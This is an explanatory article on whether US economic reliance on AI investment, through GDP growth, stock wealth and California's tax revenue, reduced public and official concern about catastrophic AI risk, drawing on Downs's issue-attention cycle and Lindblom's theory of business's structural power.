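# Economic dependence on the AI investment boom and concern about AI risk

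## The claim and the theory behind it

From 2024 on, it became visible that spending on data centers, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence (AI) was adding to US economic growth and that the rising share prices of AI-related companies were adding to household wealth. Over the same period, a number of AI researchers and company heads warned that advanced AI could cause severe, large-scale harm, up to human extinction. The warnings drew little political attention for how serious they were. One explanation is that the United States had come to depend on the AI boom, so officials and voters could see what holding AI back would cost them.

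The explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that officials became unwilling to restrain AI because they feared losing the investment and the growth that came with it. The second is that people whose jobs, pensions or savings depended on the boom became less concerned about AI risk. A president may, for example, refuse to regulate AI while the public grows more frightened of it. Concern about AI risk here means worry about severe harm from advanced AI. It does not include dislike of chatbots or of data centers' effect on electricity bills, which can grow at the same time.

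Research on Canada comes close to the claim about governments. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish AI debate, cites work that describes Canadian institutions "freezing out" controversies over AI and traces this to the goal of promoting the country's AI sector as a national imperative. But this finding is about a country's ambition to have an AI industry, whereas by 2025 the United States already had one that it could lose.

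The theory's plausibility also depends on which restraints officials were supposedly unwilling to impose. Restraint can mean any measure that slows, limits or puts conditions on the development of advanced AI. The least expensive measures are disclosure rules, which require a company to publish how it tests its models and report serious incidents. Mandatory testing before release, licenses for the largest training runs and legal liability for damage would cost companies more. The most expensive is a pause, in which companies stop training more capable models altogether. A disclosure rule takes up some staff time, too little to matter to shareholders, while a long pause would remove much of the reason for building the data centers. Fear of lost growth could therefore easily explain resistance to a pause, but it explains resistance to disclosure rules poorly unless officials saw them as a first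 step toward more expensive rules.

### From ChatGPT to the alarm of 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November.

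Alarm about AI risk had eased by February 2025, when governments met in Paris. The French hosts called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Alarm returned in 2026, much of it about the harm that new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could do to computer security.

AI investment was rising during the lull in the middle of this sequence, which makes the economic explanation attractive. But a much older theory also predicts a lull after an alarm for most public issues, even without an investment boom.

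### Downs's cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs proposed the theory in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), where he tried to work out how long the public's new interest in pollution would last. He argued that public attention to a domestic problem follows an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. Researchers still use the theory. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), for example, draws on it to study news coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh.

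The cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public notices, often after dramatic events, and feels a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon. In the third, people gradually realize how much fixing it would require. In the fourth, intense public interest declines, usually as the public discovers a newer issue. In the post-problem stage, the issue lingers in what Downs calls a "twilight realm". Interest occasionally revives, and any agencies and programs the government created while people were paying attention remain.

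The economic explanation of weak attention to AI risk rests on the third stage, cost realization. For Downs, the cost includes money, but large groups of people would also have to give something up, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. In his main example, more driving causes congestion and a great deal of smog, but it also gives mobility to millions of Americans, who keep buying cars for that reason. Shutting down any of the polluters would therefore hurt the rest of the country too. In a harsher example, he says many well-off white suburban residents valued their distance from poor and Black people, so equal access to suburban life would take away something they wanted to keep.

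Downs allowed that a new technology can sometimes remove the harm and keep the benefits, at a cost only in money, and he thought Americans tended to assume at first that nearly every problem had such a fix. The counterpart in AI is the hope that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make advanced AI safe without anyone having to slow its development. Someone who holds that hope has not reached cost realization, however large the boom is.

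Downs describes three reactions among those who do reach it. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress thoughts of it, and some get bored; most feel a mixture. He did not need to distinguish these reactions because all of them lower attention, but the differences matter a good deal for AI. A discouraged person may still think the danger is real and simply expect nothing to come of saying so. A bored person may not have changed any belief, and boredom can set in without a cost to trigger it. Suppression best fits the claim about voters, because someone who avoids thinking about a danger may well report less worry to pollsters.

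The comparison with cars is imperfect because drivers know that they drive, while people may not know that their retirement funds hold shares in chipmakers, and may never connect a rule on AI testing with their account balances. Voters have to make that connection for cost realization to affect them as Downs describes, and the size of the boom alone does not show that they did.

### Whether AI risk meets the conditions

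Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. He wrote that those that do generally share three features to some degree. A minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The suffering comes from social arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem has no exciting qualities of its own, or no longer has any.

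AI risk fits the condition about benefits well. The activity that creates the danger also creates products and construction work and raises share prices, and the companies that gain most are among the richest in the world.

The condition about suffering is only half met. Most of the harm described in the 2023 warnings lies in the future, so the majority is not suffering from it, but neither is any minority yet. In Downs's examples, such as poverty and poor public transportation, millions of people still have the problem after media coverage fades, whereas extinction risk has no such group. Attention to it should therefore be even more fragile than the cycle implies, for reasons unrelated to the economy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to build a public movement over AI, argues that talking to people directly about existential risk will not build one. The think tank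 CFG, which co-wrote the paper, lists obstacles in its summary that include people's avoidance of thoughts of death, their poor feel for exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to which they could relate such a harm. These obstacles would limit attention even in a country with no AI industry, so they are alternatives to the economic explanation.

The condition about excitement is the hardest to apply to AI risk. Films often show machines turning on people, and AI companies make news every few months. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research on English-language news which found that coverage of generative AI spikes around major breakthroughs and policy debates. An issue with that many new events may never go long without renewed attention. Kostoulas (2022), in *‘Up With Ecology’*, recounts that Downs expected the environment to fade more slowly than other issues because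 people can see dirty air and water, and the media can dramatize what people can see. The media can do the same with a model that breaks into a computer network, but not with a probability of extinction.

### Attention, worry and support for policy

The cycle is a theory of attention, meaning how much people, media and politicians think or talk about an issue. The claim about voters concerns worry, and attention and worry can move in opposite directions. In *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*, Bowman (1996) uses the sociologist Robert Cameron Mitchell's distinction between salience, the immediate personal interest people have in an issue, and strength of opinion, the degree to which they regard it as a serious national matter. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. CBS News and the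 *New York Times* asked that question ten times between January 1994 and January 1995, and the environment reached 1 percent only once. Yet in May 1994, 47 percent of Americans called pollution a very serious threat to people like themselves.

The economic explanation fits less well with pollution in the 1970s, the case Downs was writing about, because worry rose after attention had dropped and the costs had become real. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, reviewed the polls of that decade. In 1965, 17 percent of Americans put cleaner air and water among the three problems, out of a list of ten, that most needed the government's attention; by April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent did. Mentions of pollution in open-ended questions then fell sharply, as the cycle predicts. But the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973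 to 66 percent in 1976, after Congress had passed strong laws and while the country was spending billions on cleanup. In 1977, 68 percent preferred paying higher prices and taxes to living with more pollution, up from 60 percent two years earlier. The series on air pollution starts after the peak of attention, so it doesn't show how worried people were in 1970.

Support for policy is a third, separate matter. Bowman describes a pair of questions in which solid majorities favored laws that would cut pollution and raise product prices, but then showed considerable resistance to paying more for the products themselves. In the last of a series of General Electric surveys, in 1981, nearly half of respondents said they would pay $5 to do something about air pollution, and 6 percent said they would pay $500. She warns against reading much into the exact figures, because most people have never thought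 about such trade-offs and small changes in wording affect the answers. A similar pattern is plausible for AI, where a voter could stay worried, stop talking about it, and support a testing law while opposing a pause.

People who work on AI policy have often paid most attention to the issue's salience. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht writes that they have long expected AI to rank soon beside the cost of living and abortion in issue polls, but his own view is that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Neither outcome would show how worried people are about AI. Worry about one AI risk also doesn't simply replace worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments that people who had seen apocalyptic warnings about AI remained alert to its present harms, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

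### Criticism of the cycle

A common complaint against Downs is that many issues, such as gun control in the United States, do not follow his cycle. Goss and Lacombe (2023), in *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*, collected about 4,400 letters to four newspapers from 1980 to 2019 and found that gun control used to flare up and die down but had become a lasting issue. The growth came entirely from supporters of regulation. They attribute it to repeated mass shootings and efforts to loosen gun laws, combined with growing hostility between the parties.

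An early statistical test supported the theory more than the complaint suggests. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which is consistent with Downs's remark that an issue never quite returns to its old obscurity. But counting reorganizations by decade is too coarse to reveal a two-year lull like the one after 2023, and a peak does not show why interest fell afterward. Peters and Hogwood also set apart issues driven by outside crises, such as wars and energy shortages, which they did not expect to fade in the same way. AI risk would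 join that group if there were a series of serious AI accidents.

Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith (2015) discuss further faults: the scheme has too many stages, it leaves out how attention to one issue can raise or lower attention to a related one, and it neglects the new institutions that can keep an issue going. The point about related issues applies to AI, where anger over jobs or electricity prices might strengthen the fear of catastrophe or displace it.

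The state of the economy also matters. Kostoulas reports a Dutch study by Gerard Breeman and Arco Timmermans (2008) in which attention to the environment rose in good times and fell in bad ones, apart from surges after striking events. If attention to AI risk followed the same pattern, an AI boom should have left voters with more room to think about it. The economic explanation requires the opposite, so it can be right only if prosperity has a different effect when it comes from the same source as the danger.

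Downs also never made clear whether people realize the cost before or after the government acts, as Peters and Hogwood point out. They observe that the costs often become apparent only after a law has passed and officials have tried to carry it out, and by then agencies exist that will outlast the public's interest. The economic explanation requires the earlier timing, because Americans would have had to learn from the boom what restraint would cost before they had borne any of that cost. The main objection is that the US federal government had never enacted a costly AI-safety policy, so Americans had no costs to realize.

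## How much of US growth and wealth came from AI investment

Americans could come to fear the cost of restraining AI only if the boom had given them a lot to lose. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected total of more than $800 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole buildout, from 2025 to 2032, to take a larger share of the economy than the canal, railroad or telecom booms did.

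How much this added to US growth is much less clear. For 2025 alone, economists' estimates ranged from almost none of the growth to almost all of it. Most of the disagreement comes from a few accounting choices, the most important being how to treat imports.

### How imports cancel out investment

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually estimate it by adding up spending:

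GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other categories include spending on goods made abroad, and US GDP includes only domestic production. If a US company buys servers from a factory in Mexico, investment rises by the price of the servers, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change.

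The effect is large for AI because the most expensive part of a data center is the equipment inside it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern rack holding 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, about two-thirds of which pays for the rack itself. If the rack comes from abroad, the import offsets about $3 million of the investment, and at most $1.5 million can count as US production. Racks usually come from abroad, even when an American company such as Nvidia designed the chips. Asian firms manufacture most of the chips, and in 2025 the finished servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

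Economists measure a category's contribution to GDP growth, roughly, by multiplying its share of GDP by its own growth rate, so a small category can grow very fast and add little. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing by Bivens for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, gives the example of data center buildings. Spending on them grew by about 40 percent in a year but made up only 0.1 percent of GDP, so it contributed about 0.04 percentage points to growth. Computers and software are much bigger categories, and estimates of AI's contribution depend mostly on how economists treat them.

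Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve apply this method to software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. For each category, they multiply its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its inflation-adjusted growth in the current quarter, then multiply by four to annualize the result and add a small correction for compounding. They do the same for exports and imports of computers and parts. They then multiply these trade figures by capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods, because some imported computers are laptops for households rather than servers.

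Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives their results for the last quarter of 2025. Spending in the four categories added 0.75 percentage points to the annual growth rate, but net imports of computer equipment subtracted 0.61 points. The AI buildout therefore contributed 0.14 points, less than a fifth of the figure for spending alone.

In early 2026, AI investment contributed about 1.18 percentage points to growth before net imports were subtracted, a little over half more than the previous quarter's 0.75 points. Subtracting 0.45 points for net imports left 0.73 points, which was about a third of the quarter's 2.1 percent growth and five times the previous quarter's figure. Because the contribution after imports can change this much between quarters, a single quarter's figure, high or low, is weak evidence of how much the economy depends on AI.

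Another problem, which every estimate shares, is that the national accounts have no line for AI. Soto and colleagues therefore have to count whole categories that include ordinary office computers and power equipment for factories. They leave out communication equipment, which includes the networking gear in data centers but also mobile phones.

### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known figure came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chief economic adviser to President Obama. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. Furman did not subtract imports. Panday and Gruenwald, writing for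 the ratings company S&P Global, arrived at a similar figure, 80 percent, for growth in private domestic demand. That measure excludes trade, so imports cannot lower it, and they noted that a large and growing part of the hardware was imported.

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports from technology investment over the same half-year. This reduced the investment's contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3, and the second-quarter contribution was 0.6. GDP shrank at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter and grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the second, for average growth of 1.6 percent. Technology investment net of imports therefore supplied a little over a quarter of the half-year's growth, compared with Furman's figure of 92 percent.

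These percentages also depend on the rest of the economy. The economy was weak in early 2025, so anything that kept growing would have looked like the main source of growth. In the third quarter, GDP grew at a 4.3 percent rate. Consumers added 2.4 points of that, and technology investment net of imports added 0.2 points, or about 5 percent of the total. Companies were still increasing their purchases of computers at an annual rate of 46 percent. Technology's share of growth had fallen sharply mainly because consumers were spending more and software investment had slowed.

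Another widely quoted figure, from two economists at the St. Louis Fed, is that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of growth. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* applies it to the third quarter of 2025. That can hardly be right, since the economy grew 4.3 percent that quarter and 39 percent of that is 1.7 points, several times what equipment and software contributed even before subtracting imports. The figure fits the first nine months of the year much better, and Patro and Rubinton (2026) name that period in the abstract of *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*. Growth averaged about 2.5 percent over those months, so AI's share would be about 1 point. A contribution that large suggests that they did not subtract imports. They also counted research and development, along with equipment, software and data center construction.

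*AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, by the investment adviser Carson Group, attributes 0.8 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth in 2025 to computer equipment and software, apparently without subtracting imports. But Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero", mainly because much of the spending went to imports and so added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

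*5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that the estimate of zero is too low because it leaves out buildings and cooling and power equipment, much of which is American, as well as spending on AI services that the national accounts record as investment. Morningstar's estimate for 2025 is 0.4 points, or 0.6 if official statistics did not undercount investment in computer equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues give a related reason the official figures may be low. When a US company designs a chip and has it made in Taiwan, the profit it earns in the United States should appear as an export of services, but statisticians may not capture all of it.

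By the middle of 2026 the contribution was larger, though its size depends on what is counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley calculates that information-processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. But that equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers as equipment lowers the share to 44 percent, and also subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36 percent. Knightley's own estimate is about a third of growth.

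| Source | Period | Imports subtracted? | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, reported by Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points; about 20% of growth |
| Patro and Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 (third quarter in press reports) | Apparently not | 39% of growth |
| Carson Group | 2025 | Apparently not | 0.8 points; 36% of growth |
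| Morningstar | 2025 | Yes | 0.4 points |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Gizmodo | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | Yes | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 points; about 35% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% of growth |

The figures net of imports are the right ones to use for US production. Apart from Goldman's estimate of zero, they show AI investment contributing roughly a fifth of growth in 2025 and a third in the first half of 2026. Those shares are large for one kind of investment but far below 92 percent.

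The evidence for 2024 is thinner and suggests a much smaller effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, reports a Goldman Sachs finding that AI had added $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Goldman's analysts thought the true figure was about 0.3 points because official statistics missed much of the activity. The news aggregator Briefly carries an even lower estimate for AI infrastructure, 0.02 to 0.03 points between 2022 and 2024. Large technology firms were already spending heavily in 2024 (Carpinelli and colleagues count $245 billion of capital spending), but growth depends on how much spending increases, and the largest increases came later. An official who worried in 2024 about losing AI-driven growth would have been worrying mostly about future growth.

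### What the economy would lose without AI

Even if AI's share of growth is measured correctly, growth would not necessarily fall by that much without the AI investment, because some of the electricians, borrowed money and electricity used for data centers would go to other uses. When Furman published the 92 percent figure, he said that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower, which would help other industries, and that this could "in very rough terms" make up about half of what AI had contributed. By that estimate, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been between 0.8 and 0.9 percent without AI, which is weak but well above 0.1 percent.

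Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument in a December 2025 presentation, saying that the AI sector's demand for capital raises the cost of financing and crowds out investment elsewhere (Brainard 2025). By late 2026, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power was down 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction was down 22 percent. How much of this decline AI caused is uncertain. Knightley points to the end of federal subsidies for chip factories, and Bivens to tariffs and other policy uncertainty. If those are the main causes, other investment would not recover when AI investment fell, and the economy would depend on AI more than Brainard's argument implies.

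Furman later tried to measure the effect properly in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one without the data center boom. He counted only the spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend, because companies would have bought some computers anyway. That extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP. The model then accounts for the effects on the rest of the economy, including higher interest rates.

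The result was that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in AI-related share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Both figures measure the increase in the level of GDP after more than two years, so even the larger one added less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. In an economy of roughly $34 trillion, 0.6 percent is about $200 billion a year.

Furman's figure is lower than the Federal Reserve staff's partly because he left out software, one of the largest items in their count, and partly because he removed the normal trend. He also left out any productivity gains from using AI, which he considered small so far. He warns that a different model could give a different answer. His result does fit Morningstar's point that if the central bank raises interest rates to contain the extra demand, the boom may mainly lead to higher interest rates rather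 than higher GDP.

The losses from a sudden end to the boom could be larger than the gains from having it. In Furman's model, an end to the buildout together with the loss of the AI share gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. Bivens was more worried in early 2026. By rounding up aggressively, he could get the combined effect of investment and share prices close to 1 percent of GDP, and he thought losing all of it quickly might push the economy into recession. Investment and share prices would probably fall together. As the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* notes, companies are building because they expect future profits, so the doubts that brought share prices down would also stop much of the construction.

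A long pause in training is probably the only restraint on AI that would cost close to this much. Companies that had to test their models before release would still need data centers to run the products they already sell.

### Share prices and household spending

In Furman's simulation, the stock market matters about as much as the construction. He found that seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan gave a higher figure, attributing 75 percent of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to AI-related stocks over a similar period. The figures presumably differ because the two men counted different companies as AI companies. Both figures overstate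 the role of AI itself, since firms such as Amazon and Alphabet also make a lot of money from shopping and advertising.

Rising share prices add to GDP through the wealth effect: people whose shares have gone up spend a little more of their income. Bivens works through what would happen in reverse. In early 2026 US households owned about $40 trillion in shares, and share prices stood at about 40 times company earnings, a level he says the market had exceeded only around 2000. If the ratio fell to 30, slightly above its long-run average, and earnings stayed the same, shares would lose a quarter of their value, or $10 trillion. A standard estimate is that people change their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they gain or lose. So:

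$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion

That is about 0.65 percent of GDP. Bivens thinks a fall of this size would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Relative to the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half as large as in the 2006–2009 crash. Much of the wealth lost in that crash was housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose.

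Knightley's estimate of the boost from AI is somewhat lower, at 0.44 percent of GDP, but his method is odd. He starts from a $33 trillion rise in household financial assets since late 2022 and assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each dollar, which gives about $500 billion. He then spreads this over the whole period since late 2022, which gives $144 billion a year. Bivens instead assumes that spending changes by 2 cents per dollar of lost wealth in every year that the wealth stays lower. Treated that way, Knightley's inputs would give a boost of $500 billion a year, more than three times his figure. Knightley also credits AI with the whole rise in household financial assets, which is surely too much. This raises his estimate, whereas spreading the spending over several years lowers it. Furman's model implies a boost of about 0.3 percent of GDP from the stock market. That seems the safest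 of the three estimates because he isolated the AI gains first.

Most of these gains went to people who were already well off. According to Federal Reserve data cited by Knightley, the top fifth of households by income hold 72 percent of the country's wealth and the bottom three-fifths hold 15 percent. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. The top tenth of households own 85 percent of all stocks, according to a report by the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC.

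Most households hold little of the very large paper wealth that AI created, and this concentration also weakens its effect on spending. Knightley cites a 2025 Federal Reserve paper that estimated that the top fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. If the whole $10 trillion loss in Bivens's example fell on the top fifth, they would cut their spending by about $80 billion rather than $200 billion.

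### Jobs and prices

The boom raised employment much less than it raised share prices. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data center buildout had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.3 points including the effect of the stock market. In a labor force of around 170 million, 0.3 points is roughly half a million people. Many of them would work in shops and restaurants where richer customers were spending more, so it would be hard to notice that they had benefited from AI.

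*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), described job creation over 2025 as near zero, so national job figures gave people no reason to associate the boom with plentiful work. Workers were also hearing that AI was costing jobs. Knightley cites a count of US layoff announcements in which, by August 2026, AI had been the leading stated reason for five straight months, with 112,713 announced cuts, or 24 percent of the total. Companies may blame AI partly because investors tend to like that explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reviewed the research and found small and mixed effects on the labor market so far.

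Carollo and colleagues found a clearer effect on prices, with data centers driving up the cost of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that consumer prices for memory chips, which go into phones, cars and televisions, were at one point more than 170 percent higher than a year earlier. A household with little money in shares could easily have felt that the boom was costing it money.

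### California's tax revenue

State budgets can depend on AI share prices far more than the national economy does, and California's is the clearest case. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters there, and the state relies heavily on income tax from high earners, including tax on their profits from selling shares, so its revenue swings with the stock market. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state had a record surplus of $97.5 billion in 2022 and then an estimated deficit of $56 billion over the next two fiscal years.

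In November 2025 California's nonpartisan budget adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), warned that recent gains in income tax were tied to a stock market that was probably unsustainable, and it made its forecast deliberately cautious. The Washington Examiner's *California faces $18 billion budget deficit in 2026-27* reported the office's finding that the market had risen by 50 percent in two years, mostly because of a few technology companies. In January 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration instead assumed that the strong tax collections would continue. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that this raised expected revenue by $42 billion compared with the budget passed in June 2025. In the governor's budget, the State of California attributed $21.2 billion of higher income tax to capital gains and $13.3 billion to tax withheld from pay, which rose partly because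 of higher wages in technology.

By May, revenue was running $25 billion above even the administration's optimistic January projection, CalTax (2026) reported. The analyst attributed almost all of the increase to enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom. The state was still heading for deficits because spending had also risen. Later that month, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a crash like the one after the late-1990s dot-com boom could leave revenue $100 billion short.

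By late 2025, then, California officials had dollar figures for the state's dependence on the AI boom. The same may not be true of other states, because few have as many AI shareholders and several have no income tax.

### When the story reached the general press

The public could have learned from the boom what restraint would cost only if people had heard that the economy depended on AI. That claim spread from financial analysts to general readers between August and October 2025. In August the research firm Renaissance Macro estimated that AI data centers had contributed more to growth so far that year than consumer spending had. On August 26 the Shreveport-Bossier Journal, a local paper in Louisiana, ran *AI infrastructure spending lifts U.S. GDP, analysts say* (2025), which put the contribution for the year at a modest 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. By the end of September Deutsche Bank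 was telling clients that AI machines "appear to be saving the US economy right now".

Furman posted his calculation on September 27, and *Fortune* reported it on October 7 with the 0.1 percent figure in the headline. On October 31, Bloomberg's *AI Is Driving US Growth With Economy Plunged in Data Blackout* (2025) called AI a "crucial engine of growth". President Trump was using the argument by November. On December 18, the Los Angeles Times (2025) ran the headline "U.S. economy was stagnant but for AI", with the 92 percent figure below it.

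The caveats were available from the start but got less attention. Goldman Sachs pointed out the role of imports in mid-September, two weeks before Furman's post, and on October 31 an article at Advisor Perspectives (2025) explained that much of the computer equipment came from abroad. Wells still repeated the 92 percent figure in 2026, without mentioning imports, in a magazine published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, told the *Washington Post* that the account had been "very intuitive", which may have kept people from looking into it further.

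These articles show when the claim was circulating, but not how many people read it or whether any of them connected it with rules on AI. Alarm about AI risk had already eased by the Paris summit in February 2025, about six months before newspapers began saying that AI was holding up the economy. Investors could have noticed earlier what they stood to lose, since AI-related shares had been rising since 2023. For everyone else, the claim came too late to have started the lull in concern, though it could have prolonged it.

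## The case that dependence restrained governments

Officials had more reason than voters to notice how much the economy depended on AI. They see growth forecasts and tax projections early, companies tell them about planned investments, and voters blame them for recessions. A government could therefore avoid restraining AI even if voters never connected AI safety with their savings. Long before the AI boom, political scientists had a theory of why governments might behave this way.

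### Structural power

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, set out the theory in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his article "The Market as Prison" (1982). He argued that business influences government in a way that no other interest group does. Scholars call this influence structural power. It exists even if no company lobbies, because officials fear losing companies' investment.

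Lindblom argues that in a market economy, owners and managers decide whether to build a plant, where to put it and how many people to hire. Voters hold the government responsible for jobs and prosperity, but it can't order businesses to invest, so it has to make investing attractive, for example with tax breaks, roads or light regulation. A politician who understands this will avoid measures that drive investment away. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, quotes Lindblom's remark that such an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured".

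The 1982 article compares the market to a prison because many reforms bring automatic punishment through unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like the idea, but no party would do it, because employers would cut jobs and move their money elsewhere. This would happen even if employers did not coordinate or intend to punish anyone.

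With AI, the sequence might begin with Congress requiring a license for the largest training runs. Companies would postpone data centers while they waited to see who got one, AI shares would fall, electricians would lose work, and voters would blame the president. A president who foresaw this would never propose the license, and might leave no record of having considered it. Structural power is therefore hard to study, because its clearest effect is that some laws are never proposed.

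Lindblom did not think business always wins, and later research suggests when it loses. In a study described in American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Issues that unite business are often prominent, so politicians can win votes by opposing business on them. Another political scientist, Pepper Culpepper, found that companies do best in "quiet politics", on matters few voters follow.

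This research mostly concerns organized lobbying, which may matter less than control over investment. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that scholars have overrated lobbying and campaign donations. In their study of the Obama administration, control over the flow of capital by large banks and corporations often mattered more, and companies sometimes deliberately withheld investment while demanding policy changes.

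If both lines of research are right, dependence on AI should restrain officials most on technical questions that few voters follow, such as how companies test new models, and least on issues like children's use of chatbots.

### Callander's race

Lindblom's theory applies to any industry that a country needs. Steven Callander of Stanford's business school asks how a new industry gets into that position. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between officials, who are trying to learn what the rules should be, and an industry that is gaining the power to block them. His argument has five steps:

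1. Officials do not yet know which rules AI needs.
2. Laboratory tests reveal only some harms. Officials learn about most of a technology's effects on society by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows.
3. As the industry grows, it also gains political power.
4. It uses that power to obtain rules that suit it and to stop those that don't.
5. By the time officials know which rules they need, they may no longer be able to impose them.

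The argument matters because waiting for evidence usually looks like the cautious choice. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had argued for holding an industry back if researchers can first learn about its dangers in the laboratory. Joshua Gans had shown that speeding up adoption can sometimes be better because the harms become known sooner. Callander added that the power to reverse course shrinks during the wait. Companies may know about harms before officials do, but in separate work, Callander and Hongyi Li found that officials have difficulty getting this information from firms that hope to profit, and that competition makes it harder.

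Step 3 is the weakest when applied to AI. Callander lists four things that turn an industry's size into political power: how many votes its workers and suppliers have, where those votes are, public sympathy, and money. AI companies clearly had money. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US elections. But AI companies employed few people relative to their value, many of their employees lived in California, which presidential candidates rarely contest, and AI was unpopular.

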